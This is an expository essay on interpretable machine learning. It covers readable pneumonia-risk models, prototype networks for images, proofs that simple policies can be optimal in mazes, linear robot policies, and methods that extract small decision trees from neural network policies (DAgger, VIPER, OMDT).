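Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the same false pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma. They could also have fixed the neural network, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining it, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned.

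Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a boosted additive model to another dataset from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one graph for each feature and ten more for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than random forests (0.846), boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843), so choosing a readable model no longer meant giving up accuracy.

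The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by AAAS, says the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had not produced a rule about it. A readable model can help find faults in a black box trained on the same data, but only if it learned the same faults.

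The heart rate graph revealed a different problem. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for every normal heart rate. If a hospital later entered actual heart rates, the model would have had no training data for the most common values. A black box trained on these records would have the same problem, but doctors would have no graph to spot it on.

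Experts can correct an additive model by deleting a graph or redrawing it. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. Deciding what to put in its place is harder. Suppose a patient's other features add up to a score of −1.5, which the logistic function converts to a risk of 18%. An asthma contribution of −0.3 lowers the risk to 14%, while a doctor's replacement value of +0.3 would raise it to 23%. The doctor has to estimate the right number from other evidence, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

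Catching the error required someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Better optimisation would not have prevented it, because an exact search for the model that best fits these records would use the asthma pattern if it improved the score. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the problem either, since the same hospitals treated them in the same way, and the corrected model might even do slightly worse on the test.

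People can find some errors without a readable model. In the New York project, some models predicted power failures perfectly, which was suspicious in itself. Incorrect timestamps had made the consequences of a failure appear to come before it. Rudin also describes a neural network for X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. Its developers discovered this, but people have to investigate a black box to find such errors instead of simply reading the model.

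When graphs are easy to read, people are also tempted to explain accidents of the data. The pneumonia model's estimate of risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be due to retirement and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they acknowledge that the second may be an artefact. They propose checking it on another sample, which is sensible before anyone edits the curve.

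### Setting constraints before fitting

An expert who already knows about a problem can prevent it with a constraint. For example, doctors could require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. The algorithm would then probably set the effect of asthma to zero, since the data alone would make it negative. The model would no longer treat asthma as protective, but it still wouldn't treat it as a danger.

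Domain experts' knowledge can also improve a black box. Modelers can constrain some complicated models so that the output only rises as a given feature increases, and an expert has to choose that feature, just as for an interpretable model. The constraint guarantees one fact about the model but doesn't reveal how the rest of it works. Rudin places these lightly constrained models on a spectrum that ends with models people can understand completely.

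Constraints can also be wrong. In the pneumonia model, risk is lowest between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above 40.5°C. A plausible rule that risk may only rise with temperature would hide the danger to unusually cold patients. Low diastolic blood pressure is dangerous too. Constraints therefore work best where experts have strong evidence about the direction of an effect over the variable's whole range.

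Experts can also lose information by simplifying features too early. In the original pneumonia project, they divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. With the original values, it had beaten logistic regression, which used the ranges, by 0.014. Most of that lead therefore seems to have come from letting the algorithm fit curves to the original values. Experts were more useful for noticing that a curve had the wrong meaning than for choosing its breakpoints.

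### Deciding what counts as interpretable

Defining interpretability is the clearest extra work that an interpretable model requires, because a black box doesn't need a definition unless someone wants to explain it afterwards. The first step is to decide whether anyone needs to understand the model. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or when people can check the output themselves, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. They consider it important for self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because people will want to know why one crashed.

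Users' preferences and habits also affect how designers present the model. Caruana and colleagues drew graphs even for yes-or-no features such as asthma, where a single number would do, because some users are less comfortable with numbers and switching between graphs and equations is awkward. They recommend keeping features in the groups doctors are used to if the model has fewer than about 50 graphs, and sorting them by importance if it has many more.

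Images need a different definition of interpretability, because sparsity doesn't help when the features are single pixels. A common alternative is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a neural network. Rudin objects that it shows which parts mattered but not how the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one picture of a dog.

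She instead starts from how people explain such decisions. A birdwatcher might point to a bird's head and throat and say that they look like those of a certain species. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and their colleagues, including Rudin, built neural networks that make this kind of comparison. They added a special layer, called a prototype layer, near the end of an ordinary image network:

1. The earlier layers convert each part of an image into a list of numbers.
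2. During training, the prototype layer finds parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. These are the prototypes. The network also learns how to measure the similarity between two image parts.
3. When a new image arrives, the network compares its parts with the prototypes.
4. For each class, it multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total wins.

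Suppose a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype for the clay-colored sparrow, with a weight of 1.2, and its throat has a similarity of 0.7 to another prototype for that species, with a weight of 1. The species' total is (0.9 × 1.2) + (0.7 × 1) = 1.78. The network predicts the species with the highest total, so it would choose the clay-colored sparrow over a species with 1.31. Users can see the matching parts and the calculation the network used to make its decision, so the explanation is not post hoc.

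Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, though harder to train. In bird classification, nobody has to design a feature for "striped head", because the network finds the prototypes itself. Experts still have to define and label the classes, decide that comparing parts is a useful form of explanation, and check that the prototypes show relevant parts of the bird instead of, say, the branch it is sitting on.

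A prototype network is still only partly transparent. A user can follow the final sum but not the earlier layers that determine why two parts count as similar. A match between two heads might depend on their color, their shape or the lighting. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models from partly interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data. Because a prototype network is only partly interpretable, it is weaker evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability than an equally accurate scoring system would be.

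### Why expertise does not replace optimisation

An expert can know which features matter without knowing which combination of them makes the best model. Rudin's collaborator who spent months adjusting a score by hand was working on a screening questionnaire for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Rudin says doctors who build scores this way are trying to solve roughly the same problem as RiskSLIM, but without writing the problem down.

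This is so slow because there are so many possible scores. Suppose an expert has 20 good questions and wants a score that uses five of them, each worth one to five points. There are 15,504 ways to choose the questions and 3,125 ways to assign the points, or about 48 million scores. Testing them all at 100 a day would take more than 1,300 years. The expert's time is better spent choosing the 20 questions and rejecting scores that make no medical sense, since those tasks are hard to leave to a solver.

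### Whether expert work can scale

One objection to hand-built features is that every new problem needs its own. The Arctic rule depends on how snow reflects light. To use it in the Antarctic, researchers would have to switch to the backward-looking cameras, because the satellite passes over in a different direction relative to the sun. A neural network can learn features for many tasks with the same general method, given enough labelled data. In *Cloud Detection over Sea Ice Using a Neural Network*, Mosadegh and Nolin take this approach with MISR images from several Arctic regions and seasons and report strong results.

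Defenders of hand-built features can reply that each feature only has to be designed once. The Arctic rule processes a scene in one or two seconds on a laptop and needs no new labels. The neural network avoids hand-designed features but needs labelled examples, which also take experts' time. And when the difficulty is messy records, as in New York, a more complicated algorithm does not remove it. The objection is much stronger for photographs, sound and text, where nobody could write down all the useful features. Prototype networks are a partial answer there, but they are only partly transparent.

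Checking a model can be harder to scale than building its features. Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model to the records of 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.783, close to the 0.784 of boosted trees. But it had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 graphs, too many for any doctor to inspect carefully. The researchers suggest sorting the graphs by how much they affect each patient's predicted risk, since often fewer than 100 matter for any one person. This makes individual predictions easier to check, but a dangerous pattern that affects only a rare group could go unnoticed until such a patient arrives.

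Large language models might take over some of this work. They could read thousands of graphs and flag those that contradict medical textbooks, and they should easily catch one that wrongly shows asthma as beneficial. They could also suggest features based on published science, such as how clouds scatter light. Local knowledge is harder to obtain, because a language model could not learn from textbooks that Con Edison added neutral cables after accidents. It might find out if it had the maintenance records or could question the engineers.

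Developers would have to check a language model's suggestions as carefully as those of human experts, who were wrong about the 60-day forecast. Held-out data can show whether a proposed feature improves prediction, but not whether it does so for a misleading reason, as asthma did. A fair comparison between a language model and human experts would therefore have to count the misleading patterns each catches, as well as measure the accuracy of the final model.

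## When a simple policy can be optimal

Better features and faster algorithms help only if a good simple model exists. Researchers have checked whether one does on dozens of tabular prediction datasets, but for policies, much of the clearest evidence comes from proofs about particular kinds of problem. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a simple policy can be optimal for finding the shortest way through a maze.

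In their mazes, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible, and k box-shaped obstacles stand in its way. In two dimensions, the obstacles are rectangles and the agent can move up, down, left or right. An agent that tries to enter an obstacle stays where it is. Every such maze in d dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique tree of depth

O(log k + 2^d).

The O means the depth is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. In two dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two questions.

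### The proof in two dimensions

One of the paper's examples has a goal at (0, 0) and two obstacles. Obstacle A spans x = 3 to 6 and y = −1 to 1. Obstacle B spans x = 1 to 3 and y = −6 to −3. The agent may walk along an obstacle's edges but not through its interior.

1. **Draw the lines.** Extend every edge of an obstacle into a full line, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal. This gives four vertical lines (x = 0, 1, 3 and 6) and five horizontal ones (y = −6, −3, −1, 0 and 1), which cross at 20 points. The lines cut the plane into regions. Since all the edges of obstacles are on lines, each region is either completely free or completely blocked.
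2. **Move only between crossings.** Suppose a shortest route runs sideways between two neighbouring horizontal lines and later turns up. Any obstacle between these lines fills the whole height of the gap. The agent can therefore turn up sooner, at the first vertical line it meets, and make the rest of its sideways moves along the next horizontal line. The new route is free and has the same length. Repeating this change produces a shortest route that goes first to a corner of the agent's region and then from crossing to crossing.
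3. **Solve the small maze.** A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the distance from each of the 20 crossings to the goal. From (1, −1) it is 2. From (6, 0) it is 8 instead of 6, because the agent has to walk around obstacle A.
4. **Locate the agent.** Binary search finds the two vertical lines on either side of the agent by asking about the middle line first, then about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The same method finds the two horizontal lines. An agent at (2, −2) is between x = 1 and x = 3 and between y = −3 and y = −1.
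5. **Pick the best corner.** For each of the region's four corners, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. From (2, −2), the totals are 4 through (1, −1), 6 through (1, −3), 6 through (3, −1) and 8 through (3, −3). The agent goes to (1, −1).

Finding the smallest of four totals takes three comparisons. Within a region, the distance to a corner is a weighted sum of the coordinates, such as (x − 1) + (−1 − y) for the corner (1, −1), so an oblique tree can make each comparison with a single test.

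The agent has to go through the whole tree only once. After that, it follows instructions such as "move left while x is greater than 1", and each crossing is always followed by the same next one.

### Choosing among optimal policies

Six routes of four moves lead from (2, −2) to the goal, and four of them pass through (1, −1). The second step of the proof replaces one shortest route with another, so it depends on there being more than one. Mansour and colleagues show two optimal policies for the same maze, one of which needs a much deeper tree than the other. If every state had only one optimal action, there would be no simpler optimal policy to choose.

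Planning software usually returns whichever optimal policy it happens to compute. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for a program called Storm that solves fully specified MDPs, uses the board game Orchard as an example. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Storm's policy for the game needs a decision tree with 15 layers, partly because Storm chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. The tutorial finds a small tree within a minute, but only by both searching among other policies and adding new questions by hand, such as whether there are more cherries left than any other fruit. The small tree amounts to the rule "pick the fruit of which most is left".

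*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports problems that have an optimal policy of depth two, even though the optimal policy Storm computes doesn't fit into a tree of depth five. In its most extreme case, with about a million states, a tree that copied one optimal policy had 393,000 questions. Another optimal policy needed none, because it always took the same action, or a random one wherever that action was unavailable.

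A small tree can be enough in a large problem for three reasons. An optimal policy may visit only a few of the states, so the tree can ignore the rest. Many states may offer only one action. In other states, a random action may do as well as any other.

### What the maze theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the designer knows where all the obstacles are, because the tree contains their coordinates. The obstacles' edges must also be parallel to the axes. A designer could approximate a diagonal wall with many small boxes, but each box would add more lines.

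The basic theorem assumes that every move succeeds. Mansour and colleagues extend it to mazes in which each move fails with the same probability α and leaves the agent where it was. A step takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, or 1.25 if one move in five fails. This lengthens all routes by the same factor, so the shortest route remains the shortest.

The result can change if the agent sometimes slips sideways. In a small maze that Andriushchenko and colleagues use as an example, every move has a 10% chance of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring cell. The only optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and needs a tree of depth four if each question tests a single coordinate. The best tree of depth two averages 13.3 steps, or 4% more. In one cell, it has the agent push against a wall until it slips into the cell above. This maze therefore has a tradeoff between simplicity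 and performance, but a mild one, since even the optimal tree is small.

The tradeoff was larger in a bigger maze from the same study, where a good policy needs a tree with more than eight layers. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the best tree the researchers found within that limit scored 0.76. Their search stopped after 20 minutes, so a better tree may exist.

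A region in d dimensions has up to 2^d corners, so comparing them can take 1,023 questions when d is ten. The agent also needs a separate binary search in each dimension, which takes about d × log k questions in total. The theorem's formula leaves out this factor of d, so it is accurate only when the number of dimensions is fixed.

Mansour and colleagues offer a partial remedy for problems in which most coordinates start at zero. They suggest that a doctor choosing drug doses is like someone navigating a maze whose obstacles are unsafe doses. Ten drugs give ten dimensions, but if a patient starts on only two of them, only 2^2 = 4 corners have to be compared. But real patients respond unpredictably to drugs, which violates the assumption about moves.

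### A shallow tree can still be huge

A maze with 100 obstacles can have 201 vertical and 201 horizontal lines, which divide the plane into 202 × 202 regions, or about 40,000. Sixteen questions, eight in each direction, are enough to find the agent's region, not counting checks for whether it stands exactly on a line. Three more are enough to find the best corner. But the whole tree needs a separate branch for nearly every free region. In three dimensions, 24 questions can distinguish more than eight million regions.

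Like the ten-question tree described earlier, this policy is easy to use for one decision but too large to read as a whole. Even for one decision, the tree would show only that the agent chose (1, −1) because its stored distance to the goal is 2, not why the distance is 2. A map of the maze would explain the distance much better.

Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call their policy interpretable simply because it is a tree. They prefer to measure interpretability by the time it takes to compute one action and by the size of the whole policy written out as a program. The maze tree would do well on time and badly on size. In their experiments, neural networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. They also cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique ones, and the maze tree is oblique.

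The objection limits what follows from the proof but doesn't refute it. Mansour and colleagues showed that an optimal policy doesn't have to be deep. Their title makes a broader claim because it treats depth as a measure of interpretability.

### Linear policies for simulated robots

A linear policy calculates each action as a weighted sum of the state variables, so the whole policy is a table of weights, or matrix. Control theorists have long known that such a policy can be optimal. In the linear quadratic regulator, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost grows with the squares of the state and action. Under mild conditions, the best action is always a fixed matrix times the state.

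Walking robots don't satisfy these conditions, because their feet hit the ground and their joints turn. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, nevertheless found good linear policies for six simulated robots that researchers use as standard tests. Other researchers had already trained linear policies for these robots, but Mania and colleagues used a simpler method:

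1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Make a small random change to the weights and let the robot run. Then make the opposite change and let it run again. Do this for many random changes.
3. Shift the weights towards the changes that earned more reward than their opposites, and further where the difference was larger.
4. Repeat.

They also rescaled the state variables to make them comparable, and for some robots ignored the random changes with the poorest results. The table gives the best score any of their linear policies reached. It also compares the average linear policy with the best neural network after the same number of simulated steps. The network scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues took them from published graphs.

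| Robot | Best linear policy | Linear policy, equal training | Best network, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 365 | 361 | 120 |
| Hopper | 3,909 | 3,306 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,722 | 5,024 | 11,500 |
| Walker | 11,389 | 4,205 | 3,500 |
| Ant | 5,146 | 2,072 | 2,500 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | no comparison | no comparison |

The linear policies did better than the networks on three of the five robots on which the two were compared, but on HalfCheetah the network scored more than twice as much. The networks date from 2018, so these results don't show how linear policies compare with current methods. At the time, the best scores for Walker and Humanoid were well above any others that Mania and colleagues had seen.

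High scores also don't always mean good walking. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. A score of 11,600 requires movement, but some policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which discusses the same experiments, suggests that these tests reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. The simple policies might therefore fail on a real robot.

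Whether a matrix of weights is interpretable depends largely on its size. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
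- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If it moves left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Anyone can work out from the weights that in both cases the car pushes the way it is already going, which builds up its swing.

The same exercise is much harder for Walker, which has 17 state variables and six actions, and so 102 weights. A person could calculate one action by hand, but the force at each joint depends on all 17 measurements, and the robot's gait emerges over hundreds of steps. It would be easier to find out whether the robot walks or hops by running the simulation than by studying the matrix. A linear policy of this size is simple to compute and store but hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state variables was the most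 useful predictor of how interpretable a policy for a given task would be.

### Problems without a small policy

Some problems have simple rules but no simple optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes one whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1.

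The solution is easier to see in binary. Doubling s moves its digits one place to the left, and the agent earns the reward when the first digit is 1. Action 1 changes a digit further to the right, which reaches the first place several steps later. The optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

As s rises from 0 to 1, this digit keeps switching between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, H is 10 and the policy has 2^11 = 2,048 pieces. A tree that compares s with thresholds needs a leaf for each piece, though it can be only 11 comparisons deep. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of straight pieces a policy needs to earn even 92% of the optimal reward grows exponentially with H.

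Yet the rule fits in one sentence. With digit H + 1 added as a feature, a tree with a single question is optimal, as in the earlier example of the 20 switches.

Dong and colleagues recommend planning for such problems. The agent stores the simple rules of the environment and looks several steps ahead before each move, so it needs no compact policy. A person can read the rules, but would also have to follow the search to understand a particular action.

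For other problems, features could help only if they were themselves very hard to compute. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, describes a family of MDPs whose states consist of yes-or-no components. Each component's next value depends on only a few others, so the whole problem has a short description. Under a widely believed assumption about computational complexity, circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the problem cannot compute a good policy for every MDP in the family, even if "good" allows returns far below the optimum.

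This result rules out neural networks of reasonable size as well as trees, so it doesn't show that interpretable models perform worse than black boxes. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related class of MDPs in which finding the optimal action for a given state is NP-complete. Dong's example is more relevant to the choice between a simple model and a complex one, because a short rule exists there and is hard to see only because of the model's form.

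### Go, chess and the missing test

Nobody knows whether games such as Go and chess have a readable policy that plays as well as the best programs. Mansour and colleagues mention both games as areas where researchers have built strong black boxes but have found no interpretable policy, and they leave open whether one exists. The negative results don't rule one out, because they concern families of problems that grow without limit, and a Go board has a fixed size. The failure to find one so far is also weak evidence that none exists, because a short policy might depend on a feature of the position that nobody has thought of, like the binary digit in Dong's problem.

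In very small games, an algorithm can search for a decision tree and check whether it achieves the optimal value. For a version of tic-tac-toe, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an optimal tree no more than eight questions deep. This result doesn't tell us much about chess, where nobody can calculate the optimal value.

According to the Rashomon argument, where many models are good, a simple one is likely to be among them. Two papers extend the Rashomon idea to policies, but neither shows that a simple policy is likely to be among the good ones. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines the set of good policies by expected return instead of loss, but it studies how hard these policies are to tell apart and doesn't show that any of them are simple. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten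 and Spieker, 2025) uses the term for neural networks that behave identically but rely on different features. Since all these networks take the same actions, choosing among them cannot produce a simpler policy.

Extending the Rashomon argument to policies is therefore an inference, not an established result. Rudin remarks that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise. In the mazes, many policies are optimal even without noise because several routes tie for shortest, but not every problem has so many ties.

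The argument also assumes that similar models perform similarly, which is often false for policies. Suppose an agent has to walk from the left end of a corridor of 100 cells to the exit at the right end. A policy that moves right in every cell reaches the exit. A policy that does the same except in cell 50, where it moves left, never gets past that cell, even though the two policies agree in 99% of the states. By contrast, two classifiers that agree on 99% of inputs can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point.

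In 2021, Rudin and colleagues asked for a general test that would show in advance whether a problem has a good simple policy, but none exists yet. Mansour and colleagues list extending their theorem to other settings and kinds of noise as open problems. For a small problem with known rules, an exact search can sometimes find the best decision tree of a given depth. Otherwise, the practical option is to train a simple policy and compare it with a neural network.

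Testing a simple policy can be quick. Mania and colleagues trained a linear policy for the humanoid to a score of 6,000 in a median of 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. If the simple policy matches the network, the network isn't needed for that task. If it does worse, the search may have missed a better simple policy. On Walker, for example, about four out of five runs failed, although good linear policies exist.

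## Copying a neural network or solving for the best small tree

Researchers can improve a linear policy by making small changes to its weights, but this approach works badly for a decision tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and sometimes changes the action in many states at once. Researchers therefore usually train a neural network (the teacher) by reinforcement learning and then fit a tree (the student) to the network's actions. Fitting the tree is an ordinary prediction problem, with states as inputs and the teacher's actions as labels, so a greedy method such as CART can do it.

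### From behaviour cloning to DAgger

The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes there, then trains the student to choose the same actions. But the recording covers only situations a good player gets into. A student trained on an expert's laps in a kart-racing game sees mostly the middle of the track. When it makes a mistake and drifts to the edge, it has no example of how to get back, so it is likely to make another.

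*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student picks the wrong action in a share ε of the states on the teacher's path. The student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, there is roughly a 10% chance of a mistake during the run, and one mistake can affect up to 100 steps, so the student's total penalty may be up to 10 higher on average. If the student recovered from every mistake immediately, the difference would be only 0.1.

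Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Let the teacher act, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act. For every state it reaches, ask the teacher what it would have done there, and add the answer to the data.
3. Train a new student on all the data so far.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, and keep the student that does best in validation.

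The student is now taught what to do at the edge of the track, because it has been there. If it disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states it visits, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver needs five steps to get a kart back on course, then u = 5, and with the same T and ε as before the bound falls from 10 to 0.5. If the kart goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning.

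DAgger beat earlier methods on the kart game, where the teacher was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program. The teacher has to stay available to label new states, which is tiresome for a person but no problem for a network.

### VIPER and the states that matter

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. A small tree has to get some states wrong, so it matters a great deal which ones. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state the weight

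weight(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher. Many networks estimate these Q-values anyway. For networks that only give each action a probability, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead.

Suppose a cart is balancing a pole. When the pole is almost upright, pushing left is worth 50 and pushing right 49.5, so the state's weight is the difference, 0.5. When the pole is about to fall, one push is worth 40 and the other 0, so the weight is 40. Before each round of training, VIPER resamples its data in proportion to these weights, which makes the second state 80 times as likely to be drawn as the first. CART then fits a tree to the sample as usual.

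Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which counting a student's disagreements with its teacher leads to choosing the worse student. The student may only go left everywhere or go right everywhere. Going left agrees with the teacher in nearly all the states it leads to but earns no reward, while going right often disagrees but earns almost as much reward as the teacher.

The weight is a crude measure when there are more than two actions. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight even though confusing the two good actions does no harm. The proof of a better bound than DAgger's, without the factor u, applies only to students whose training loss has a single valley. A tree's loss doesn't have that shape, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

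VIPER worked well in the tests reported in its paper. For the video game Pong, VIPER and DAgger copied a network that won all 21 points, with the screen described by a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. To match the network's score, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), and DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On a cart-pole task, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved a perfect score. The tree for the simulated robot HalfCheetah was much larger, with 9,757 nodes, and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the network it copied.

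A person can hardly read a tree with 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check, which is an easier standard. In a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree of 31 nodes that never lost in testing. But a logic solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The teacher network didn't make this mistake, but nobody could rule out that it made others. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, the solver proved within five seconds that the tree never loses.

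### Solving for the best tree

If a small tree copied from a neural network does badly, we can't tell whether the copying went wrong or no good small tree exists. The readable programs that Rudin and colleagues discussed in 2021 left the same doubt. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) removes this doubt for small problems with a method called OMDT, which doesn't copy a neural network. OMDT takes a complete description of the Markov decision process and a maximum depth, and looks for the tree with the highest expected return.

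The starting point is a standard way to solve an MDP with linear programming, a technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, so that a visit at the first step counts 1, at the second γ, at the third γ² and so on. With r(s, a) as the expected reward, the program maximises

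Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to one equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a), where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a.

The left side is how often the agent acts in s, and the right side is how often it reaches s, either by starting there (with probability p₀) or by moving there after an earlier action (with probability P).

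A hypothetical machine starts cold, and γ = 0.9. Running it cold earns 0.4 per step and leaves it cold. Warming it up takes one step that earns nothing, and running it warm earns 1 on every step after that. If the operator warms it up, x(cold, warm up) = 1. For the warm state, the equation is x = 0.9 × (1 + x), so x(warm, run) = 9 and the return is 9 × 1 = 9. If the operator always runs the machine cold, x(cold, run) = 10 and the return is 10 × 0.4 = 4, so warming it up is better.

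A more common version of the program solves for the value of each state, but the policy does not appear in it explicitly. With frequencies, it is easy to see which actions the policy takes, and so to restrict them. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables and constraints that force the policy to be a tree:

- Each question in the tree uses exactly one feature and one threshold.
- At each question, a state goes left or right according to which side of the threshold it is on.
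- Each leaf has exactly one action.
- A state that ends up at a leaf takes that leaf's action, and no other.

The last of these needs a trick, because a linear program can't contain an "if". For every state, leaf and action, the program requires that

turns towards the leaf + c − questions on the path ≤ π,

where c is 1 if the leaf prescribes the action and π is 1 if the policy takes it in that state. Suppose three questions lead to the leaf. A state that turns the right way at all three gives 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so π has to be 1. A state that turns away once gives 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which leaves π free.

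One more constraint links the tree to the frequencies:

x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

If the tree doesn't take action a in state s, π is 0 and the frequency must be 0 too. If it does, no frequency can exceed the limit, because all the frequencies add up to exactly 1/(1 − γ). In the machine example, they add up to 10 under either policy.

The program therefore determines the questions, the leaves' actions and how often each state is visited together. Gurobi, a commercial solver, uses branch and bound to find better and better trees until it proves that one is the best or runs out of time.

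### Thirteen problems, eight leaves

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth three, which have at most seven questions and eight leaves. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher, the optimal policy with exact Q-values, so a badly trained network can't explain any of its failures. They gave each method two hours on one processor core and repeated every run three times. In the table, 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of the best policy of any size. A small tree can score below 0 because random actions may be better than the wrong fixed ones.

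| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Average time to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Frozen Lake 4x4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Frozen Lake 8x8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
| Frozen Lake 12x12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | not proved |
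| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | not proved |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 | not proved |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | not proved |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | not proved |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | not proved |
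| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |

OMDT's trees came close to the best possible return in eight of the 13 problems, scoring at least 0.92, and in seven the solver proved that no better tree of depth three exists. In the other five problems the trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70, though some of them may fall short only because the search ran out of time. Vos and Verwer conclude that there is no trade-off between performance and interpretability in small environments, but the five lower scores don't support so strong a claim.

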